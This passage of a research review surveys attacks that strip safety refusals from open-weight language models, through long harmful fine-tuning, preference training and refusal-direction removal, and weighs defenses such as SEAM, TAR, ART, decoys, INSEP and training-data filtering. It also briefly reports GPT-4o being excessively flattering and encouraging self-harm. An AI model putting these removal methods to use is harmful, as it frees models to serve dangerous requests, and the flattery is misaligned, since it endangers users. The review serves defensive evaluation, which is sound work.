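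The approximation for SEAM holds only near the weights where the developer measured the gradients. Both gradients change as the weights move, and nothing keeps them opposed after release. The defense assumes that an attacker won't move the weights far enough for the gradients to stop opposing each other.

### Continuing the attack for 3,375 updates

If these assumptions matter, the protection should weaken as an attack continues. Zloczower and colleagues tested this on six of the fifteen defenses. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning try to create a stable region, Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack, and SDD uses a coupling. They applied each defense to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β.

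They then fine-tuned every defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful questions and answers. Three epochs in batches of eight gave 3,375 updates, 45 times as many as in Lee and colleagues' hundred-example attack. They repeated each attack at learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, which made 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. The harmfulness score is an average from 0 to 1 that accounts for how useful each answer would be to someone making the request, so it isn't an attack success rate. Capability is the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

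Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 defended runs. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, the rise came during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference to final harmfulness. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

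Other combinations of model and defense turned out differently, as these four examples at the highest learning rate show.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
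| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA finds the safety examples that a trial attack makes the model forget and gives them more weight in training. On Zephyr, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates, which is the only clear case of lasting resistance. But the defended Zephyr started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. Some of its harmlessness may come from being less capable, and every user of the released model would get that weaker version.

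The attack on Qwen3 with VAA ended with a capability score of 0.255, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. A harmful but useless model doesn't count as a success, so the attack had arguably failed by the end. An attacker could still stop earlier, when harmfulness was higher. The collapse that CTRAP is designed to cause was much milder on Zephyr, where capability fell by 0.073 while harmfulness rose almost to the level of undefended Llama-3.1.

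### How far the results reach

Nobody adjusted these attacks to the defenses. The first version of Zloczower and colleagues' paper, *One Step to the Side*, claimed that specially designed attacks had broken every defense it evaluated. The current version, *A Few Steps Further*, claims only that continued training wears down the resistance it measured, and that most current defenses delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. An attacker who knew the defense might need less training, but the 72 runs don't show how much less.

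Each run used a single seed. RepNoise's results varied widely between seeds, which is a reason not to rely on any one curve, including VAA's on Zephyr. The smallest increase, 0.022, could easily be noise. An average increase of 0.372, with every run increasing, is much harder to explain as noise, even though all the runs shared the same data and ordering.

The experiment used one harmful dataset and varied the length of training, but not the number of different examples. An attacker with 100 examples could also run 3,375 updates, but the model might merely memorize the examples. The early measurements were taken while the learning rate was still warming up, so they may overstate how many updates a shorter, separately planned attack would need. The experiment tested particular versions of the six defenses. The researchers adapted SAM-unlearning from a different task, and they chose the settings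 of four defenses partly using the same capability questions whose results they later reported.

None of the six tested defenses removes harmful representations, so the evidence on RepNoise comes from the studies that changed its seed, training program and data. SEAM wasn't among the six either. Whether it would resist a longer attack is an open question, although its coupling is no better protected after release than the tested defenses were.

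Recovery training and layer freezing were also missing, and the results apply to them to different degrees. Like the six defended models, a model trained on recovery examples is protected only by its released weights. Its training loss doesn't prepare it for even small weight changes. The deeper Llama-2 did better than the original after a short harmful attack, but judging from other defenses, this gap would probably shrink with more training. Continuing the same attack would test this directly.

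Longer training can't undo a layer freeze, because the provider enforces it at every update, but it can give the unfrozen layers more time to learn harmful answers. Freezing worked in some of Lee and colleagues' tests, such as those with five harmful examples on Llama or a single trainable layer on OLMo-2-13B. Those tests stopped after three epochs, so the successes have been shown only for short training.

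### Changing the training objective

Nearly all of these attacks minimized the ordinary loss on harmful answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six fine-tuning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Four of the methods, including LoRA, used the ordinary loss and differed in which small set of numbers they trained. The other two, DPO and ORPO, used preference training, which gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. ORPO does something similar but keeps the ordinary loss as well:

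$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=L_{\text{ordinary}}+\lambda L_{\text{preference}}$$

The training data covered 390 harmful questions, and the researchers tested the resulting models on 1,900 others. ORPO was the most effective method overall and the only one that worked well on Gemma-2, which largely resisted the four methods that used the ordinary loss. ORPO reduced capability only slightly. The average score over the four models was 74.7 before any attack, 73.6 after ORPO and 68.5 after LoRA.

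To look for an explanation, Zhang and colleagues decoded Gemma's activations into words at each layer as it processed one harmful question. The later layers yielded apologies in the original model and after LoRA training, expressions of hesitation after DPO, and harmful content after ORPO. This fits the idea that the preference term suppresses refusal while the ordinary loss teaches the model what to write instead, but one question is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

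ORPO also uses more information than LoRA, because each training example includes a refusal to avoid. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO trained on the same refusals and was less effective. The study tested released chat models with no special protection against fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether ORPO would defeat VAA, recovery training or any other defense.

DPO generally worked best for restoring safety to the altered models, although it noticeably reduced Llama-3.1's capability. A different method worked best for attacking. Some methods made Gemma less safe when used to repair a copy that had resisted the original attack, so a provider that receives a fine-tuned model from someone else would need to test it both before and after repairing it.

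Gemma's results also show how easily a developer can mistake resistance to one objective for resistance to fine-tuning in general. The model would have looked fairly robust to a developer who tried only the ordinary loss, even with all four methods.

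## Removing refusal without fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a model can also edit its weights directly, without training it. SEAM, TAR and similar defenses try to control what happens when an attacker follows the gradient of a harmful loss. A direct edit doesn't follow that gradient, so it may bypass these defenses.

### A direction that controls refusal

At each layer, a model's activations for a token are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these points for harmful and harmless instructions. In each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations made the models comply with harmful instructions, and adding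 it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Permanently changing the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs. The change had little effect on the models' other abilities and required no examples of harmful answers. On HarmBench, Qwen 7B's ASR rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B's rose only to 22.6% with its standard system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation), but to 79.9% without it. The prompt offers little protection in an open-weight model because whoever runs the model can leave it out.

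*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found families of directions that can control refusal, not just one, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. It found that the directions differed, but that pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused.

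OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b seems to be an exception. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing one candidate direction reversed 4% of refusals and removing another reversed none. Removing a third stopped 88% of them, but only by making the output incoherent. The model family is still vulnerable to fine-tuning, since Wallace and colleagues reduced the larger gpt-oss-120b's refusals to nearly zero with further training.

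### Testing SEAM and TAR

SEAM is meant to make a model less capable during harmful fine-tuning, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Neither prepares a model for an edit that removes the refusal direction.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of several models and removed the refusal direction from each. The table gives the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after removal. BeaverTails is another collection of harmful requests.

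| Requests | No added defense | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% or 77% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against the edit on AdvBench and HarmBench. The edit also did not trigger the loss of capability that SEAM is designed to cause, as the model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. The TAR model resisted better but was much less capable even before the edit, scoring 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the original model. Prefilling was far less effective than the edit against these models, raising SEAM's ASR on BeaverTails only from 2% to 6%.

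The two figures in some of TAR's cells come from different tables in the paper. Both tables are supposed to report the same full search, and they agree for SEAM and for TAR on BeaverTails. Kuo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The higher HarmBench figure fits their other results better, because they report 52% for TAR after only five attempts, and adding attempts can't lower the rate. Some results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama also vary between tables. With SEAM, its ASR on BeaverTails after removal is 38%, 23% or 43%, depending on the table. The defenses clearly have a weakness, but the exact rates are uncertain.

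### One success in 96 attempts

Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit on the 8-billion-parameter models. They counted a request as a success if any variant produced a harmful answer, so SEAM's 73% ASR is for all the variants combined, not for any one edited model. They also measured ASR with fewer variants, chosen either at random or by how well they worked on a separate set of requests.

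| ASR after removal | 1 random | 20 random | 1 selected | 10 selected | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 39% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 49% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 56% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 19% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 52% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 30% | 66% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

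A random edit usually achieves little, but an attacker can test a few and keep the best. One edit selected this way defeated SEAM on most BeaverTails and AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, one selected edit failed, but using five raised the success rate to 90%.

With one selected edit, TAR's ASR on BeaverTails was 6%, compared with 5% before any attack. It rose to 26% over all 96 attempts because different edits succeeded on different requests. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing from a single edited model, and would have to keep many edited copies and check all their answers to gain more. The rates for the unedited models were measured without such a search, so comparing them with the rate over all 96 attempts exaggerates the effect of any one edit.

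### Rehearsing the removal

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). "Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction. ART resembles TAR but simulates a different attack. During training, it removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, then updates the weights to make harmful answers less probable in that edited copy. ART can be used alone or added to another defense.

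On Gemma-3-1B, adding ART reduced the ASR after removal from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. Used alone, ART reduced it from 93% to 49%. The reductions of "10%-20%" in the paper's abstract appear to be percentage points, since a drop from 76.6% to 50.4% is reported elsewhere in the paper as a 26% reduction. With ART alone, Gemma also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

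A further test on Llama-3.1-8B included both fine-tuning and refusal removal. The fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. A different classifier judged the answers, so the refusal-removal results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

| ASR on BeaverTails | After fine-tuning | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 76.6% | 99% |
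| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both attacks, but the model still answered 43% of harmful requests after one and 67% after the other.

### Longer refusals and decoys

ART repeatedly simulates removing a direction during training. Another approach spreads the refusal signal so widely that removing one direction has less effect. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the signal. They trained three models on 5,711 ordinary examples and 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation.

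After removal, the new models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the original models. The edit also damaged the new models more. The share of coherent answers from Llama-2-7B fell from 100% to 89%, and its MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. That fits the idea that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities. But the main comparison is with the original models, not with models trained on the same number of short refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from making the refusals longer.

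Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, try to mislead the attacker about where refusal is located, without moving it. They alter a small number of neurons so that harmful prompts produce a large extra signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares harmful and harmless prompts then mostly finds the decoy and removes that instead. This takes about two minutes on one GPU and requires no fine-tuning.

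With decoys, the attack success rate (ASR) of standard removal stayed below 10% across six model families. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 1.8% with decoys and 85% without them. When the attacker adapted to the defense by removing several directions, the ASR on that model rose to 65%. Under the same attack, the ASR was 58% for the best defense that requires training. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does not fine-tune the model and has no copy of it without the decoys. The assumption about the copy would fail for any model whose developer had already released the original.

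### Making the direction hard to find

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. If $p$ is a prompt's position along that direction, INSEP reduces

$$d=\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p]\right)^2}{\text{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p]+\text{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}$$

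The ratio is large when the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread within each group. On Llama-3.2-1B, training reduced that gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the typical spread from 0.39 to 1.33. Other parts of the loss preserve the original model's refusals and ordinary answers. A different linear classifier could still separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but removing the direction it used did not restore harmful answers either.

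Brugere and colleagues also retrained six earlier defenses on eight models and tested all seven with four kinds of direction removal and with prefilling. These tests are an outside check on ART and two other defenses built against direction removal, ReFAT and AMRA. ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is removed, and AMRA disguises the refusal signal and adjusts later layers to decode the disguised version. Booster was designed to resist fine-tuning. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns are for Llama-3.2-1B.

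| Defense | Average harm, all models and five attacks | Harm after the worst removal attack | Harm after 100 fine-tuning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.717 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.637 | 0.769 |

ART did very well on Llama-3.2-1B but much less well on average, and ReFAT's average was worse than having no defense. AMRA's average is low partly because it damaged the models. Only 54% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were coherent with AMRA applied. The comparison did not include longer refusals or decoys.

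INSEP's developers ran this comparison themselves and used the other defenses at their published default settings, so an independent team might rank them differently. When attackers searched for the direction in more places, INSEP's worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B rose to 0.328, still below the undefended model's 0.795. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes the direction on the defended model.

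All seven defenses did poorly against fine-tuning, scoring between 0.705 and 0.790 after 100 steps of harmful training, close to the undefended model. INSEP made refusal much harder to remove without fine-tuning but had almost no effect against fine-tuning, while SEAM had the opposite weakness.

### Lacking knowledge or withholding it

Removing a direction adds no knowledge to the model. If the edited model correctly explains how to do something dangerous, it must already have had that knowledge, and safety training had only stopped it from answering. A model without that knowledge might comply just as readily but give no useful answer.

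An attack success rate can't reliably distinguish these cases. The judge Kuo and colleagues used for their main results classified exchanges as harmful or not, without checking whether the instructions would work. Their results are therefore direct evidence that the models stopped refusing, but only indirect evidence of what harmful knowledge the models contained. Kuo and colleagues argue that pretrained models already contain much harmful knowledge, which would explain why removing refusal is enough to get harmful answers.

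Tests of knowledge can also make a model seem ignorant of things it still knows. The first TAR model, for example, seemed to have lost its knowledge of biological weapons until Qi and colleagues changed the question format. Better evidence that knowledge is missing would be the failure of many attacks that supply no relevant information. One failed attack isn't enough, because another might succeed.

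Fine-tuning on harmful answers is harder to interpret because it can both make a model willing to use what it already knows and teach it something new. The size of the dataset helps distinguish these effects. The ten examples that broke Llama-2's refusals could hardly have taught it the content of all the harmful answers it then gave.

The distinction matters less for some kinds of harm. One of Arditi and colleagues' examples is a request for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. Any model that writes well can invent such an article, so removing specialist knowledge wouldn't prevent it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust open-weight safety will require defenses that eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal. That could work for requests that depend on dangerous technical information.

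## What durable safety in open-weight models would require

A defense can withstand one attacker and fail against another who trains a little longer, so calling it "robust to fine-tuning" means little by itself. A useful claim specifies the attacker, the largest attack budget tested and the drawbacks for ordinary users. It also matters whether the defense protects only the model's refusals or keeps dangerous facts out of the model entirely.

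### What a robustness claim should include

Lee and colleagues drew five checks from the failures of layer freezing and weight repair.

| Check | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defense | Freezing and removing the top two directions both ended with no refusals |
| Report the range in which the defense holds | The frozen Llama still refused after five harmful examples but not after 100 |
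| Test harmless requests | One repair restored 98% of refusals but also refused 66% of harmless prompts |
| Compare with a matched control | Against an attack that spreads the weight change, shrinking the update worked as well as filtering it |
| Give the defender something observable | The detector caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs |

A developer could pass the first check in name only by telling the attacker about the defense but not letting them redesign the attack. Truncation failed completely only when the attacker changed the training loss to defeat it.

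The last check suits a provider, but a developer that releases a model's weights never sees the attacked copies. It can only attack its own copies before release and publish the results.

Zloczower and colleagues also suggest plotting how harmfulness and capability change as the attack continues. They borrow the idea from research on image classifiers, where Carlini and colleagues advised checking that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't produce more successes. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

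The same graph should include an undefended model under the same attack. If the defended model ends with a harmfulness score of 0.1 and the undefended model ends at 0.5, the defense has probably helped. If both end at 0.1, the attack was too weak to test the defense.

Developers also need to repeat each attack with different random seeds. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent runs, its true success rate could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as

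$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a defense holds in every run, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 63% after three runs, 45% after five and 14% after twenty. Three seeds can show that a defense fails, but they are weak evidence that it always holds. Zloczower and colleagues' own 72 runs meet the other two requirements but not this one, because each used a single seed.

### Searching for the strongest attack

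All this takes many runs, and results are hard to compare because developers of defenses have chosen different attacks and scores. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a shared toolkit that grew out of *SafeTuneBed*, automates much of the work. It includes nine attacks: six forms of harmful fine-tuning, two that fine-tune on harmless data, and one that changes the model's internal representations while it runs.

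For each model $m$ and attack $a$, an automated search tries 40 training configurations $c$. It keeps the most harmful result among those that leave the model useful:

$$H(m,a)=\max_{c\,:\,U(m,a,c)\,\ge\,0.9\,U_0(m)}S(m,a,c)$$

$S$ is the StrongREJECT harmfulness score, from 0 to 1. $U$ is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and $U_0$ is accuracy before the attack. A model that starts at 45% must therefore score at least 40.5% after the attack. Without this limit, the search can select a model that is harmful but nearly useless. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the search selected for harmfulness alone.

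Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defenses. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 within the capability limit. A fine-tuning variant called jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging, with an average score of 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close, averaging 0.82 when it trained all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. An attacker therefore gains little from the more elaborate method.

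Larger models were no safer in a smaller test with LoRA and 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81.

The researchers then applied seven defenses to three models of about 8 billion parameters. RSN-Tune, which strengthens located safety neurons, had almost no effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B, where average harmfulness over the malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Booster and SDD did no better. TAR reduced the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not help the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that protects selected layers, cut MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, about the same as guessing, yet harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

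Some of these defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned Booster's settings against this attack and then searched again for the best version of the attack. Qwen3-8B's harmfulness was 0.07 with the tuned defense, instead of 0.56, so Booster can help on some models when a dataset contains a little harmful material. But it doesn't stop a determined attacker, since no version of Booster or TAR kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models under the full LoRA attack.

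TamperBench still falls short of the first check. Its search adapts the learning rate and other settings to each model but doesn't produce a new attack for each defense, so the worst score it finds may not be the worst possible. It also leaves out some ways of changing a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several that researchers have seldom tested against tamper-resistant models, including pruning, merging two models and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues add that researchers haven't agreed on whether to measure an attack in tokens, steps, computation or effort.

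### Raising the attacker's cost

Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defense can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". This is the weak resistance that Rosati and colleagues described. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper on TAR, is optimistic and calls tamper resistance a tractable problem. But Casper and colleagues point to a large gap between developers' claims and independent tests. Developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more, while outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred steps.

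The main objection is that computation is cheap, and Casper and colleagues raise it themselves. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A rough formula for the total cost is

$$C=n\,C_{\text{run}}+C_{\text{data}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tuning attempts. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran attacks of about 10,000 steps that took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each processor, one run would cost about $100 and twenty attempts about $2,000.

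O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data may cost much more than the computation. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating WMDP, the collection of tests and texts about hazardous knowledge that researchers also used to evaluate TAR. From this they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time for a good set of dangerous training texts. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much this would hinder attackers.

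The reply is plausible for specialist knowledge but not for refusal. Ten examples were enough to break Llama-2's refusals in 2023, and public datasets contain thousands more. Zloczower and colleagues took all 9,000 of their harmful examples from one such dataset.

Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, others can download it without repeating the attack. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models already exist. A defense that multiplies the cost of an attack by a hundred could still deter someone working alone, but it would do little against a group that intends to publish the result.

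They nevertheless want more work on tamper-resistant training, as one safeguard among several. Existing methods train against only a narrow set of attacks, and using more varied ones might produce resistance that generalizes better. They also suggest running such methods for longer, or during pretraining.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Kuo and colleagues would rather eliminate harmful knowledge than make attacks harder, but RepNoise and TAR show how difficult it is to remove that knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to stop a model from learning it.

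Researchers removed texts about biology that someone could misuse from a model's training data. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biological threats. About 92% of the main training data contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which documents were just ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

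O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which cut 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final training phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of that phase's data.

The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, but they had to revise the test first. A model that always chose the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the model the choices and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each one.

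Before any attack, the filtered models did about as well as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations a model produces for harmful text. On the harder version of the test, they scored no better than chance. The filtered models also matched the unfiltered model on questions unrelated to biology.

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack far better than those with circuit breaking, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

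This defense has resisted fine-tuning longer than any other described so far, but it only slows the learning of biology and does not stop fine-tuning from removing refusals. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing facts, which takes longer than restoring suppressed ones.

The experiment also had limits. The models were less capable than other open models of their size, had not been trained as chatbots and answered only multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might recover more. An attack that altered the models' internal activations did surprisingly well on the standard questions, but not on the harder version.

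#### Supplying the information in the prompt

The strongest objection to filtering is that a model can explain information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Someone who gives a filtered open model a search tool could therefore get around much of the protection.

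Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts. But none of the defended models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking that was meant to stop the model from using supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for dangerous information could also read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. This answer is reasonable for a simple fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for information scattered across many technical papers, where a model could save the reader a lot of work. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than other people do, so a model ignorant of biology may also search it badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

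The same weakness can be useful to a provider that runs the model itself. The provider could give only trusted customers access to a database of sensitive biology.

#### Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent

Filtering works much less well when the harmful behavior requires no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. If so, filtering can't make refusal durable, even if it works well for biology.

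Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from the wider literature. Filtering seems to last when it removes whole fields of science, but not when it removes niche topics or general tendencies. They leave open what to do about knowledge with both good and bad uses. For example, a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack a computer network as to defend one.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to count against filtering, even for biology, but the filtering was only partial. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. The gpt-oss training data contained about half as much biology-related text, yet the two models did similarly well on biology tests after the researchers removed their refusals. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering. However, halving the amount of text is very different from removing nearly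 every document that mentions a subject. If a model can learn a fact from one document, it doesn't matter much whether the training data contains five such documents or ten. The two results are compatible if filtering has to be nearly complete to work.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats. They had another language model rewrite the documents to include errors, then added the altered versions to the final training phase. This offered no clear improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even incorrect text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

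### Judging a release by its worst fine-tuned version

A developer can also test how dangerous a model would be once attackers remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues did this before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking.

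For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers, gave it a web browser and removed its refusals. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the researchers' baseline for human experts. Testing only the released model would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from it.

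On other tests, including one on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model on average did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing.

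The researchers trained the model on 264 security challenges, but its hacking results changed little. Any improvement on the professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too early, which brief specialized training didn't fix.

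OpenAI labels models "High" if they could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for example by helping novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests.

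Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The gpt-oss study is therefore an important precedent, though OpenAI ran most of the tests and judged the results itself.

Such a test finds only the worst version its designers managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and a small amount of specialist data, and they accept that they may have underestimated what the model can do. Attackers can also use methods invented years later on the same weights. But the test gave the attacker a large budget and OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers could match. The result is therefore more reassuring for the near future than for the model's whole life, since nobody can recall the weights after release.

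#### Comparing a release with existing models

Wallace and colleagues gave heavy weight to marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models. If another open model is just as capable, withholding a new one prevents little harm. Their comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but didn't do the same to the open models they compared it with.

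Used alone, this standard could allow danger to rise gradually. If developers accept any model that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points, even though no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and recommend considering absolute risk too.

The capability gap between open and closed models affects how soon this could matter. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the research organization Epoch AI that found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The gap may have changed since then. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High capability in biology and chemistry. If the gap had stayed at 6 to 12 months, open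 models would have reached similar ability between January and July 2026.

Closed models can therefore give developers of open models some warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, the developer of an open one has perhaps a year to filter its training data, test attacked copies or decide not to release it. After release, the developer can do much less. OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside testers found it excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. It couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading that model over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

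They suggest releasing a model in stages, first to a small group of testers and later to everyone, so the developer can find problems while it still controls access. They also discuss keeping some layers on the developer's servers during this period, which might prevent users from changing the whole model. But this would slow the model down, and researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.

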